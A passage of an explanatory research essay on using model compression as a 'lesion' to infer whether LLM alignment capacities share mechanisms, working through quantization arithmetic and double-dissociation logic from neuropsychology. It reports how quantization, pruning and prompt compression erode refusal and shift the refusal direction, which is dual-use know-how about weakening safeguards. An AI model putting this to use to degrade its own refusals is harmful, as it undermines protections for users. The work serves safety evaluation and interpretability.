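# Using compression as a lesion to find which alignment capacities share mechanisms

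## What is compression, and how could it serve as a lesion?

A large language model writes text one word or word fragment at a time by doing arithmetic on billions of numbers adjusted during training. Compression makes a trained model smaller or reduces the computation needed to run it. Engineers compress a model by storing its numbers less precisely, deleting some of them, or replacing a large table of numbers with two small ones. Almost every widely used language model runs with its numbers stored in fewer bits, according to Ferrara (2026) in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, and developers rarely repeat their safety tests on the compressed copy.

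Compression also damages a model, and it can damage some capacities much more than others. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, compared a small Llama model from Meta with a copy stored at 4 bits per number. The copy's refusal rate on harmful requests was 62 percentage points lower, but its score on a standard measure of text quality was higher.

Neurologists have long learned from damage like this. If a patient loses one ability in a stroke but keeps another, that is some evidence that the two rely on different parts of the brain. It is less clear whether the same reasoning works for a compressed language model, and the answer depends a good deal on what compression does to the model's weights.

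### How compression works

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers it learns in training. They are stored in rectangular tables called matrices, which are grouped into layers. A mid-sized model has a few dozen layers. The model turns each piece of text into a list of a few thousand numbers. Each layer multiplies that list by its matrices, adds the result back to the list, and passes the updated list to the next layer. These intermediate lists are called activations. Activations differ with every prompt, while weights stay fixed once training ends. The original, uncompressed model is called the full-precision model and is the baseline for everything that follows.

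Quantization stores the weights, and sometimes the activations too, with fewer bits. In the simplest version every weight moves to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *AWQ*, write the rule for a group of weights stored in N bits as

Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), with Δ = (largest absolute weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

Here Δ is the spacing of the grid. With 4 bits the divisor is 8. Take a row of six weights whose largest absolute value is 0.80, so that the spacing is 0.10:

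| | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | −0.80 | 0.33 | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Divided by 0.10 | −8.0 | 3.3 | 1.2 | −0.4 | 5.7 | 2.6 |
| Stored integer | −8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Weight after rounding | −0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Rounding changed five of the six weights, none by more than half a grid step. The row's output is the sum of each weight multiplied by its incoming activation. If all six activations equal 1, the output rises only from 0.44 to 0.50. But if the last activation is 10, the rounding error on that weight alone shifts the output by 0.4.

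Weights also share a grid. *Enhancing Ultra-Low-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models Through Saliency-Aware Partial Retraining* (2025) explains that a whole matrix, one channel of it or part of a channel typically uses the same scaling factor. So a single large weight makes the rounding coarser for every weight on its grid. If the first weight in the row had been −1.60, the spacing would have doubled.

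Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole parts of the network. A zero weight contributes nothing to the sum, whatever the activation. If we prune the half of the same row with the smallest magnitudes, −0.80, 0.57 and 0.33 remain, and the output drops from 0.44 to 0.10. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, describe two popular methods that do more than remove the smallest weights. SparseGPT adjusts the surviving weights to make up for the missing ones, and Wanda uses the incoming activations to judge which weights matter. Some hardware runs faster if exactly two of every four neighbouring weights survive, which further restricts which weights can be removed. Structured pruning removes entire neurons or layers rather than single weights (Wu, Semenova and colleagues, 2026, *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*).

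Low-rank factorization approximates a whole matrix as the product of two thinner ones. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength (its singular value), and singular value decomposition finds them. Keeping only the r strongest patterns approximates an n × m matrix W as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the r largest singular values and U and V have r columns each. Folding Σ into V leaves two matrices with r(n + m) numbers in total, compared with nm in W (Asante, Chowdhury and Li, 2025, *Decomposed Trust*). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 512, this reduces 16.8 million numbers to 4.2 million.

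Compression can leave a matrix's output unchanged for one input and reduce it to zero for another. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. Compressing it by keeping only the component with singular value 3 changes every weight, giving a matrix with 1.5 in all four places. Both matrices map the input (1, 1) to (3, 3). For the input (1, −1), the original returns (1, −1) and the compressed matrix returns (0, 0).

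### Four capacities and their tests

In this report, "alignment capacities" means four abilities of a model: privacy, fairness, refusal and robustness. Each is a loose everyday idea that researchers have defined more precisely with particular tests, so any conclusion about mechanisms depends on those tests.

Privacy is the protection of personal data, which a model may have memorised during training or been given by the user in conversation. To test for memorised data, Asante and colleagues use the Enron emails, a public collection of over 600,000 real messages that often ends up in training data. They prompt the model with the 50, 100 or 200 tokens (words or word fragments) that come just before an email address and count how often it completes the address, in full or in part. To test how the model handles data given in conversation, they put names, phone numbers and social security numbers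 into the prompt, ask for them later, and record how often the model discloses them and how often it declines. Sometimes they first add worked examples showing either polite refusals or successful leaks.

Fairness is the equal treatment of people from different groups. The standard question set is *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which was written by hand and expanded to 58,492 items on age, religion, disability and other attributes. In one item, the new members of a book club meet two organisers, one aged 78 and the other 22, and the question is who was forgetful. The story doesn't say, so the right answer is some version of "unknown", and a model that picks the 78-year-old has relied on a stereotype. A longer version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some names. The right answer is then the 22-year-old, and the item tests whether the stereotype overrides the evidence.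 Each story also comes with the reverse question, who was *not* forgetful, to catch models that favour one label whatever the question.

The other common way to measure fairness is by gaps in outcomes between groups. Asante and colleagues give models a census-style record and have them predict whether the person earns more than $50,000. If the model predicts yes for 30% of men and 12% of women, the demographic parity gap is 18 points. A second measure, equalized odds, also uses the true incomes. It is the larger of the gap in the rate of correct positive predictions and the gap in the rate of false positives.

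Refusal is usually scored as the share of harmful requests that a model turns down. Kadadekar takes the requests from AdvBench, a widely used list, and uses a second language model to label each reply as refusal or compliance. A different judge model relabelled 11,470 answers from the whole set of safety tests and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. That is good agreement for a study that reports drops of 12 to 68 points, but it would be weak support for a claim about a two-point drop.

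Robustness is how well a model maintains its accuracy when someone tampers with the input. The AdvGLUE++ benchmark takes ordinary classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and alters the wording in ways that mostly keep the meaning but tend to cause mistakes. The score is the drop in accuracy, so a lower score means a more robust model. For example, a model that gets 90% of the original sentences right and 60% of the altered ones has a drop of 30 points.

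### The proposal

Suppose that compression lowers a model's refusal rate from 90% to 40% but leaves its fairness score on BBQ unchanged. Refusal must have depended on something that compression damaged, and fairness must have depended on it less or not at all. So refusal and fairness may rely on different parts of the model. The proposal is to treat compression as a lesion (damage used to infer what the damaged part did), measure all four capacities before and after, and use the pattern of losses to work out which mechanisms are shared and which are separate.

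That inference is tentative, because refusal may simply be more fragile, and a little more compression might have impaired fairness too. Neuropsychologists therefore prefer a double dissociation, in which a second lesion harms fairness but spares refusal. Inferring a shared mechanism from two capacities that always fail together is even less reliable, because a heavy enough lesion will damage every capacity.

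Still, the idea has respectable precedents. Clinicians made their early maps of language in the brain by studying aphasia, the loss of language after brain injury, and *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) uses that history as a model for studying artificial networks. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), Roll, Kries and colleagues set chosen parameters to zero and score the output with a clinical test for aphasia. Neither work deals with compression or the alignment capacities.

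Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, pruned image classifiers and found "selective forgetting". Removing half the weights lowered overall accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection from 76.68% to 75.87%, but accuracy on 170 of its 1,000 classes shifted by significantly more or less than the average. The classes that lost accuracy lost far more than the others gained. Hooker and colleagues were studying which classes and images compression harms most. We can't tell from their result whether the affected classes had a mechanism in common, and the images on which pruned and unpruned networks disagreed were often hard for people too.

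### Three meanings of "separate"

"Different parts of the model" is vague, and there are at least three things that someone might mean by it.

In the most literal sense, two capacities have separate mechanisms if they depend on separate parameters. One set of weights supports refusal and another supports fairness, so deleting the first leaves the second working. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) offers a way to test this kind of claim. It prunes more and more of the weights that matter for producing harmful text and tracks how much general usefulness is lost. The parameters are separable if harmful output falls steeply while usefulness barely drops, and entangled if the two fall in proportion. The answer can differ between models. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which had no explicit alignment training, showed no separability when the researchers ablated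 refusal.

Someone might instead mean separate internal directions. An activation is a list of numbers, so one can picture it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space carry meaning. The best known is the refusal direction, which strongly influences whether a model refuses. *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026) finds one by fitting a simple classifier to the activations at each layer, with refusal or non-refusal as the label. The classifier's weights point along the direction, and projecting a new activation onto it gives a single number. Harmful prompts that the model refused gave strongly positive numbers. After a method that squeezes the prompt into a shorter form, the numbers for the same prompts turned negative and refusals stopped. (That method compresses the input, not the model, so it is an illustration here and no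 evidence about quantization or pruning.)

Separate directions can depend on the same parameters. In the toy matrix above, the same four weights handle both (1, 1) and (1, −1), yet low-rank factorization wiped out one direction and spared the other. Anyone who looked only at the outputs would see a perfect dissociation and might wrongly conclude that the two inputs used different weights. Losing a behaviour also does not show that its direction has gone. Kadadekar found that the refusal direction hardly moved in any of the quantized models examined, including models whose refusal rate had collapsed (its cosine similarity to the original stayed above 0.97, where 1 means identical).

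The remaining possibility is that the capacities depend on separate stages of processing, one on early layers and another on late layers. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, comes closest to using compression as a lesion in this sense. Deng first tested 278 pairs of short contexts that differ in one operator, such as "not", and read off the preferred answer at each layer. The middle layers often leaned towards the wrong answer, and the late layers then corrected it. Low-rank compression of the late layers was three to seven times more likely to break items with a large wrong lean than items with a small one, while quantization broke items regardless of lean. As a check, Deng muted the last 15% of the layers directly. In a 7-billion-parameter model, on a second set of 200 pairs about who did what to whom, this flipped 29.3% of the high-lean items and 3.4% of the low-lean ones.

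The contrast between low-rank and quantization damage, which Deng calls a double dissociation, is not one in the usual sense, because quantization damaged the high-lean items as well as the others. Still, the experiment has one selective lesion, one unselective lesion, and a causal check on the selective one, which together are good evidence that late correction is a real stage. The effect appeared in both families of tasks, but Deng did not test whether refusal or privacy depends on late correction more than fairness does.

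### Why a compressed model is not a stroke patient

A stroke kills the tissue supplied by one blocked or burst vessel, and a neurologist can locate the damage on a scan. Quantization keeps every weight but lowers the precision of all of them, as *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) points out. In the worked row above, it changed five out of six weights. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) contrasts this uniform effect with pruning, which selects parameters, but the usual kind of pruning still scatters zeros through every layer. Removing whole layers is most like a stroke, but it is also the crudest way to compress a model. With the other methods, a drop in refusal doesn't show which part of the model supports refusal, because the damage is spread across more or less the entire network.

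Compression also differs from a stroke because engineers design it to preserve general performance. AWQ is a clear example. Lin and colleagues found that the few weights that multiply large activations matter far more than the rest. When they stored one 6.7-billion-parameter model at 3 bits per weight, its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) rose from 10.86 to 23.54. Keeping the most important 1% of the weights at full precision reduced it to 11.39. AWQ gets nearly the same effect by rescaling those weights before rounding. It picks the scale that best preserves each layer's output on a small sample of text, called the calibration data, so the choice of sample can affect which abilities are damaged.

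Unlike a stroke, compression is usually designed to spare what a model needs for ordinary text. If a compressed model still writes fluently but no longer refuses, that pattern may partly reflect the compression method's objective rather than how the model is organized. Comparing the four alignment capacities with one another, instead of with general quality, reduces this problem somewhat, because the methods don't usually aim to protect any of them. The problem remains if ordinary text exercises one capacity more than another.

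The results of any artificial lesion also need cautious interpretation, because deleting part of a network can put it into states that never came up in training. For this reason, *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* treats its results as a stress test of the damaged model rather than a measure of what each component normally does.

### Has anyone tried it?

As of December 2026, no published study appears to use whole-model compression explicitly to map the mechanisms of all four capacities, though several come close and fall short in different ways.

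von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, have the coverage. They score privacy, fairness, robustness and safety (along with truthfulness and ethics) in the same pruned and quantized models, and in distilled ones, where a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. The main comparison takes in seven compression techniques and two base models. It is an evaluation, meant to help people choose a method, and makes no attempt to say which capacities share anything internally. The benchmark of small models by Lin and colleagues covers privacy, fairness, robustness and ethics but has no refusal test. Asante and colleagues cover the same ground for low-rank factorization. They do look inside the model, by estimating how much each layer contributes to the output, but only for robustness. Kadadekar measures refusal and bias and probes the internals, and leaves out privacy.

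The studies that go deeper into mechanisms are narrower. *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) covers only refusal. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares internal features before and after 4-bit quantization and 50% pruning, in models that take images as well as text. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) describes the mechanistic work on quantized models as fragmented, with each study looking at an isolated task or behaviour, which seems fair.

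The data for the proposal exists, mostly in tables that researchers compiled for other reasons. But even the best of those tables, from von Rad and colleagues, lacks a separate score for refusal in its headline results. Its safety score averages the refusal of harmful requests with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) and a test for refusing harmless requests by mistake.

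## When does selective damage show that two abilities have separate mechanisms?

The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term "double dissociation" in a 1955 review of the functions of the brain's temporal lobes. Researchers already knew that damage to both lobes makes it harder to tell things apart by sight. Davies (2010) points out in *Double Dissociation* that this finding leaves open whether other parts of the brain also contribute to that ability, and whether the temporal lobes do a good deal besides vision.

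Teuber had reason to be careful, because Karl Lashley's experiments on rats had shown that a selective loss can be misleading. Rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only after damage to one visual area, which suggests that the area is specialised. But damage to any part of the cortex disrupted a rat's running of a complex maze if the lesion covered more than 15% of the cortex, while the habit of running a simpler maze survived lesions of up to 50%. Someone who tested both mazes after a single 30% lesion would find a clean dissociation, but would be wrong to conclude from it that rats have separate brain regions for hard and easy mazes.

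Teuber accepted that any large lesion might have both a specific effect, which depends on its location, and a general effect, which perhaps depends on its size. This mix of effects is a severe problem when compression is the lesion, because quantization changes nearly every weight and much of its effect may be general.

Teuber's solution was to look for the opposite case as well. If temporal lesions impair discrimination by sight but not by touch, sight may just be more vulnerable. But that can't also explain why a lesion elsewhere impairs touch and spares sight. Teuber required the two lesions to be in different places. Cognitive neuropsychologists, who study how the mind is organised more than where its functions are located in the brain, later dropped that requirement and asked only for two patients with opposite patterns.

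### HM and KF

The best-known pair of patients with opposite impairments comes from memory research. After surgeons removed parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides of HM's brain, he could not commit new events to long-term memory. His short-term memory was intact. He could repeat six digits in order and five in reverse. KF, who had a severe head injury on the left side, could recall only the first of two digits he heard, but he learned new pairs of words normally.

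HM's case alone was consistent with the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory. On that theory, long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs plus something more, and HM had lost the additional part. But the theory ruled out a case like KF, whose long-term memory worked even though his short-term memory was impaired. Tim Shallice later recalled that when his colleague Elizabeth Warrington first described the case, he told her it was "theoretically impossible". They published it together, and opinion shifted towards theories with another route into long-term memory.

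KF's case was strong evidence because the theory was specific enough to rule it out. *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?* (Chater, 2003) makes a similar point about patients who can read familiar words but not invented ones. Although this is only a single dissociation, it counts against any model of reading that can't reproduce it. Similarly, if someone proposed that a language model's refusals depend on everything its fairness depends on and more, one compressed model that lost its fairness but kept its refusals would be strong evidence against the proposal. Without a theory that specific, a single dissociation is much weaker evidence.

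### What the argument assumes about damage

Psychologists wanted to learn about healthy memory from HM and KF, two people with different injuries. In 1986, Alfonso Caramazza set out the assumptions this requires. One, which he called universality, is that all healthy people have the same mental components, connected in the same way. Another, transparency, is that damage to one component does not reorganise the rest, which work as before. Max Coltheart calls this subtractivity, meaning that an injury can remove parts from the system but can't add any. Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, represents both assumptions with a diagram of boxes and arrows. Every healthy person has the same diagram, and every patient has that diagram with some boxes or arrows deleted.

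Compressed models satisfy the universality assumption better than patients do. Two compressed copies of one model had exactly the same weights before compression, but no two patients had identical brains before injury. The assumption may not hold between two different models. Researchers can also choose how to damage a model. This avoids one of the objections to double dissociation listed in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* (Ramminger, Peper and Wendt, 2023), that it relies on whatever injuries happen to occur and not on experiments.

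Transparency is more doubtful. Plain rounding or zeroing of weights roughly just subtracts from the model, but SparseGPT also adjusts the surviving weights. A capacity that survives this pruning may not have needed the deleted weights, or the adjustment may have compensated for their loss.

Patients compensate too, and Chater gives an example of how misleading this can be. In it, we can see what people get done but not their bodies. An injury to the right hand ruins someone's writing on a blackboard but not their fruit-picking, because they can pick with the left hand. An injury to the legs ruins fruit-picking but not writing, because they can write from a chair. Healthy people use the right hand and the legs for both tasks, so this double dissociation reflects only differences in how people can compensate.

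Caramazza also concluded that researchers should not average patients' scores unless the patients' damage is the same in every way that matters to the theory. If one patient scores 100% on reading and 50% on naming, and another scores the reverse, their average is 75% on both, which looks like a mild impairment of both abilities that neither patient has. Averaging scores across several compressed models could hide a dissociation in the same way.

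### How one resource can imitate two mechanisms

Even if all these assumptions hold, a single dissociation may occur only because one task is harder than the other. Shallice, in a 1988 book on what brain damage reveals about the mind, gave the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which nobody would explain by proposing a separate system for rare words. He called this kind of dissociation a resource artefact, meaning that both tasks use the same system but one needs more of what it provides.

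A small model makes this precise. Let r be the amount of some resource that is left after damage, from 1 in a healthy system down to 0. Task A needs 0.8 of the resource for a perfect score, and task B needs only 0.4:

A = min(1, r / 0.8) and B = min(1, r / 0.4)

The system has only one resource, which A and B both use. At r = 0.6, A has fallen to 75%, but B is still at 100% because it has not yet run short of the resource. A tester who saw only those two scores might well conclude that A has a mechanism of its own. At r = 0.3, B also falls, to 75%, and A drops to 37.5%.

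No amount of damage to this resource will produce the opposite pattern, in which B suffers more than A. More generally, if scores on two tasks never fall when r rises, a patient with less of the resource can't do better on either task than a patient with more. For the scores to cross, with one patient better at A and the other better at B, each patient would need more of the resource than the other, which is impossible. The core of Teuber's argument is therefore sound, because a crossing rules out every explanation of this type.

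Shallice showed that identifying a double dissociation requires comparing the two patients with each other on each task, and that comparing each patient's own two scores is not enough. Suppose two tasks depend on a single resource, and r is the fraction of it that a patient has left. On the steady task, a patient's score equals r. On the brittle task, the score stays at 100% until r falls to 0.6, then drops in a straight line to zero at r = 0.4. A patient with r = 0.7 scores 100% on the brittle task and 70% on the steady one. A patient with r = 0.45 scores 25% on the brittle task and 45% on the steady one. The second patient is worse at both tasks, and one resource explains all four scores, although the pattern could be mistaken for a double dissociation because each patient does better on a different task.

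Measurement error causes a related problem. Suppose that 90% or more counts as normal. One patient scores 99% on reading and 85% on naming, and another scores 70% on reading and 91% on naming. Each has one normal score and one much lower, impaired score. The patients differ by 29 points on reading but by only 6 on naming. If 6 points is within the margin of error, the second patient may be no better at naming than the first, and damage to a single resource could explain both patients' scores. As Davies notes, both differences between the patients have to be statistically significant, and this matters more than whether the good scores are in the normal range.

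### When damage improves a score

The argument so far assumes that less of the resource never helps. That is natural for tests of skill, but it isn't a law. Add a third task, C, which gets easier as the resource shrinks:

C = 1 − r / 2

| Resource left | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 75% | 100% | 70% |
| 0.3 | 37.5% | 75% | 85% |

Between a patient at r = 0.6 and one at r = 0.3, A falls from 75% to 37.5% and C rises from 70% to 85%. The less injured patient is better at A and the more injured one is better at C, so the scores cross even though there is only one resource. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, describes the same problem for any single component with two measurements, one that rises with the component's output and one that falls.

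Damage probably rarely makes people better at things, but Glymour mentions one way it could. If one part of a system normally suppresses another, losing the suppressor can release an ability that healthy people don't show. Psychologists usually leave such connections out of their diagrams, and he does too. Damage can also improve a language model's score for a more ordinary reason. On the Enron test, a model that has forgotten the email addresses will leak fewer of them, so damage to its memory counts as an improvement in privacy.

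It helps to test the undamaged system too. The top row of the table shows that a healthy person scores only 50% on C, so neither patient has lost anything on that task. A true double dissociation requires each lesion to worsen performance on some task.

Even a double dissociation does not prove that two abilities have separate mechanisms, because damage to a single mechanism can produce one. For example, a model's general readiness to refuse might be a single setting that works best at a middle value. If damage lowers it, the model still answers harmless questions but also complies with harmful requests. If damage raises it, the model refuses harmful requests but also many harmless ones. Compared with the undamaged model, the first kind of damage impairs refusal but not helpfulness, and the second does the reverse, which meets the definition of a double dissociation.

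### Reversed association and the state-trace plot

Dunn and Kirsner (1988), in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes*, concluded that the usual inference from dissociations to separate processes was flawed, because one process can produce double dissociations as well as single ones. They also objected to the assumption that a lesion can affect one task and leave another alone, and thought most psychologists would by then reject it. Clinical experience partly supports them. Ramminger and colleagues cite the physician Kurt Goldstein, who found that brain lesions seldom abolish one ability completely and leave all the others intact.

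What Dunn and Kirsner proposed instead was to look for a reversed association. Two scores show a reversed association if they move together across some conditions and in opposite directions across others. Neither ability has to survive undamaged. Suppose three patients have these scores:

| Patient | Reading | Naming |
|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 90% |
| Y | 70% | 70% |
| Z | 50% | 80% |

From X to Y both scores fall. From Y to Z reading falls again, but naming rises. Suppose that both scores depend on a single process and that each relation is monotone, meaning that the score only ever rises or only ever falls as the process improves. Then ordering the patients by reading score, as Z, Y, X, also orders them by the process, forwards or backwards. Their naming scores in that order are 80%, 70% and 90%. Because these fall and then rise, naming can't have a monotone relation to the process, so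 at least one of the assumptions is wrong.

The argument uses only the order of the differences, not their size. This is an advantage because nobody knows how many points of reading equal one point of naming. It also allows for scores that fall as the process improves, so task C is no longer a problem.

A state-trace plot shows the same thing in a picture. One puts reading on the horizontal axis and naming on the vertical axis, and draws one point for each patient. The severity of the damage appears on neither axis, so there is no need to measure it. If a single process p determines both scores, reading is g₁(p) and naming is g₂(p). One can work back from a reading score to p and forward again to naming:

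naming = g₂(g₁⁻¹(reading))

Undoing one monotone relation and then applying another gives a third monotone relation, so all the points must lie on one curve that either never falls or never rises. The curve can bend by any amount, and it can run flat or vertical where a score has hit its maximum. Tasks A and B from the earlier table give a rising curve with a flat stretch, and tasks A and C give a falling one. The refusal dial gives a curve that runs level and then drops. Patients X, Y and Z give a V with Y at the bottom, which no single process with monotone effects can produce.

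Real scores are noisy, so a shallow V could arise by chance. Henson requires four statistically significant differences, one on each measure for the pair that moves together and one on each for the pair that moves apart. If each score came from 500 test items, the ten-point difference in naming between Y and Z would be between three and four standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence of a real difference. A three-point difference would be about one standard error, which is very weak evidence. Henson adds that when he was writing, the statistics for judging a whole state-trace plot were less settled than those for a simple reversed association.

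Points that all fall on one curve are weak evidence for a single process, because two separate processes that degrade together would also produce one curve. This is especially likely when the lesions differ only in severity, so a plot of compressed models would need several kinds of compression as well as several strengths.

### What a reversed association leaves open

A convincing reversed association between refusal and fairness would not be enough to show that they have separate mechanisms. In *Beyond Existence*, Kadlec and van Rooij (2003) worked out what such a result does imply by checking seven possible arrangements of one or two processes against increasingly strict assumptions.

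Kadlec and van Rooij agree with Dunn and Kirsner that a reversed association rules out a single process if both scores are monotone. Dunn and Kirsner also claimed that the two processes must be functionally independent, meaning that neither is fixed by the value of the other. Kadlec and van Rooij give a counterexample in which one process has the value p and the second always equals −p². Task 1 scores their sum, p − p², and we can add a task 2 that scores p. As p rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the task 1 score rises from 0.16 to 0.25, and the task 2 score rises too. As p rises further to 0.7, the task 1 score falls to 0.21 while the task 2 score keeps rising. This is a reversed association, even though the first process completely determines the second.

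How much one can conclude depends on what one is willing to assume:

| Assumption | What a reversed association then rules out |
|---|---|
| At most one of the two scores is monotone | Nothing |
| Both scores are monotone in each process they use | A single process |
| As above, and any link between the processes is monotone too | A single process, and two linked processes that serve one task each |
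| All these relations are monotone in the same direction | A single process, and any two linked processes |

The strictest assumption is that a single process affects all tasks in the same direction. Under that assumption, a simple crossing is enough to reject a single process, without a reversed association. But the assumption excludes task C and the refusal dial by definition.

Dunn and Kirsner thought there was no way to tell two linked processes from a single process. Kadlec and van Rooij reply that two processes can be distinct even if one always determines the other. For compressed models, whether the processes can vary separately seems more important than whether they are distinct. An engineer who hopes to repair refusal without disturbing fairness needs processes that can vary separately, and a reversed association does not guarantee that they can.

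One arrangement survives every row of the table: two independent processes, with both tasks using both of them. This is the most serious limit for anyone who wants to find out which capacities share mechanisms, and the earlier numbers show how it can happen. Let there be two components, M and N. Task 1 needs 0.8 of M and 0.4 of N for a perfect score, and task 2 needs 0.4 of M and 0.8 of N. Each score depends on whichever component is in shorter supply:

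task 1 = min(1, M / 0.8, N / 0.4) and task 2 = min(1, M / 0.4, N / 0.8)

Reducing M to 0.6 lowers task 1 to 75% and leaves task 2 at 100%. Reducing N to 0.6 lowers task 2 to 75% and leaves task 1 at 100%. Reducing both to 0.6 lowers both tasks to 75%. These results form a perfect double dissociation and a reversed association, and the plot correctly indicates that more than one process is at work. Yet the two tasks share every component, and completely losing either M or N would reduce both tasks to zero.

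A score may also not be monotone in the process that drives it. Some BBQ questions call for the answer "unknown" and others for a particular person. A model with too little caution guesses on the "unknown" items, and a model with too much answers "unknown" on the others, so the average score across both is highest at some intermediate level of caution. Refusals of harmful requests may well keep rising with the same caution. A plot of one score against the other would then turn back on itself, even though only one process is involved. Scoring the two kinds of item separately avoids this.

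Henson raises a further difficulty for systems in which one component feeds another. Two early components might respond differently to a manipulation and pass their results to the same later component. Measurements at the later stage would then show a reversed association even though that stage performs only one function. In a system with feedback, the two processes could be anywhere in the loop. So if compression affects refusal and fairness differently, the difference might lie in how the model processes the two kinds of prompt, before any refusal or fairness mechanism is involved.

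### Proof or evidence

Teuber wrote that double dissociation is "what is needed for conclusive proof", and his phrase encouraged people to treat it as a rule of logic that a double dissociation implies separate modules. Patterson and Plaut (2009), in *Shallow Draughts Intoxicate the Brain*, criticise the field for the importance it gives to dissociations. They think decades of striking cases have taught us relatively little about how the brain works.

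A double dissociation, in which one person loses only the first ability and another loses only the second, does not prove that the two abilities have separate mechanisms. Chater's simplest counterexample is food allergy. One person may be allergic only to prawns and another only to peanuts, but we don't conclude that people have a separate digestive system for each food. Both foods go through the same system and differ in a few chemical details. Shallice gives an example that involves no specialised components at all. One patient might have a blind spot 9 degrees from the centre of vision and another might have one at 15 degrees. Each sees where the other can't, but the visual field is continuous, so it makes little sense to call those two places separate systems. Simulated lesions have also produced double dissociations in artificial networks with no separate module for either task.

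It is often reasonable to draw the more modest conclusion that each ability relies on at least one part that the other does not use. Bergeron, in *Functional independence and cognitive architecture*, describes patients who can recognise faces but not objects, and others who can recognise objects but not faces. This pattern suggests that each ability has some part of its own, although both evidently share the early stages of vision. Bergeron treats even this conclusion as the best available explanation rather than a deduction, since components M and N above could produce the same pattern.

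Davies treats a dissociation as ordinary evidence. It favours one theory over another to the extent that it was more likely on the first theory than on the second, and how much to believe either theory afterwards also depends on everything else we know. Davies thinks careful neuropsychologists have always reasoned this way, and that the supposed rule that a double dissociation logically proves separate mechanisms is largely a myth about them. Lawrence Weiskrantz was already pointing out in 1968 that double dissociation is logically insufficient.

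He illustrates this with a cartoon brain that has only two locations. On one theory a single system performs both tasks, and on the other each task has its own. Suppose that the single system produces a double dissociation in one pair of patients in a thousand, wherever their lesions are. If there are two systems, there is an even chance that they are spread over the whole brain, and then the figure is again one in a thousand. Otherwise each system has a location to itself. In that case the chance of a double dissociation is 10% if the two patients have lesions in different places and zero if they have them in the same place. Not knowing where the lesions are, we take the average:

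½ × 0.001 + ½ × (½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0) = 0.0255

That is 25.5 times the figure for a single system, so a double dissociation favours two systems by that factor. If we learn that the lesions were in different places, the factor rises to 50.5. Davies invented these numbers to illustrate the reasoning, so they are not evidence about real brains. Even a factor of 25.5 may not settle the matter, because someone who began by thinking a single system a hundred times more likely than two should still think it about four times more likely.

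In the cartoon, if both lesions are in the same place, the chance of a double dissociation is 0.0005 on the two-system theory, half the chance on the single-system theory. The finding would then count slightly against separate systems. Davies had no reason to consider compression, but this matters there because quantizing a model to 4 bits and to 3 bits damages much the same places. If refusal and fairness showed a double dissociation between those two copies, a quirk of a shared system might be the better explanation. Two methods that damage clearly different weights would make a much stronger case for separate systems. Teuber originally required lesions in different places, and it seems wise to restore that requirement.

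The extra support from different locations also depends on both patients having the same layout. Davies calculates that the factor would return to 25.5 if the two systems were as likely as not to have swapped places between the patients. Copies of a single model share the same layout, so this problem does not arise for them.

Machery (2012), in *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends dissociations by arguing that they support stronger inferences than brain scans do. Researchers who use scans often infer that two tasks involve different processes because the tasks produce different patterns of activity. Henson is more hopeful about scans, because they supply many measurements at once and a reversed association needs at least two. Machery's ranking has some merit, because a lesion changes the system and shows what happens, whereas a scan only records activity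 that may or may not contribute to the task. The same contrast applies to damaging a language model and merely reading its activations. However, dissociations can still fall well short of proof even if they are better evidence than scans.

Failing to find a dissociation is only weak evidence that two abilities share a mechanism. Coltheart warned that if the mind has separate components but the brain does not keep them in separate places, almost any injury will damage most of them, and patients will never reveal the divisions. With Davies's numbers, the chance of not finding a double dissociation in a given pair of patients is 97.45% if there are two systems and 99.9% if there is one. Not finding one therefore lowers the odds that there are two systems by only about 2.5%. If four capacities declined together under compression, that would be similarly weak evidence of a shared mechanism, unless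 we had an independent reason to expect compression to separate them if their mechanisms were distinct.

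## Can damage to a distributed network mislead?

Neuropsychologists usually picture the mind as boxes joined by arrows. A language model is more like a distributed network, in which each ability depends on many units and each unit contributes to many abilities. Damage to such a network can mislead by making two abilities look separate when they rely on the same mechanisms, or inseparable when they work independently.

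Psychologists have studied the first error since at least the 1970s. They build a small artificial network, damage it, and check whether the usual reasoning recovers a structure they already know. The second error has received less attention, and some of the best evidence on it dates from 2026.

### A reading network with opposite deficits

After a brain injury, some people read concrete words such as "tent" much better than abstract ones such as "fact". A patient known as PW read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Another patient, CAV, showed the opposite pattern, reading 36% of concrete words and 55% of abstract ones. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, tested whether these patterns imply that the brain has separate systems for the two kinds of word. The network in that paper shows both patterns when damaged, even though it has no separate component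 for either kind of word.

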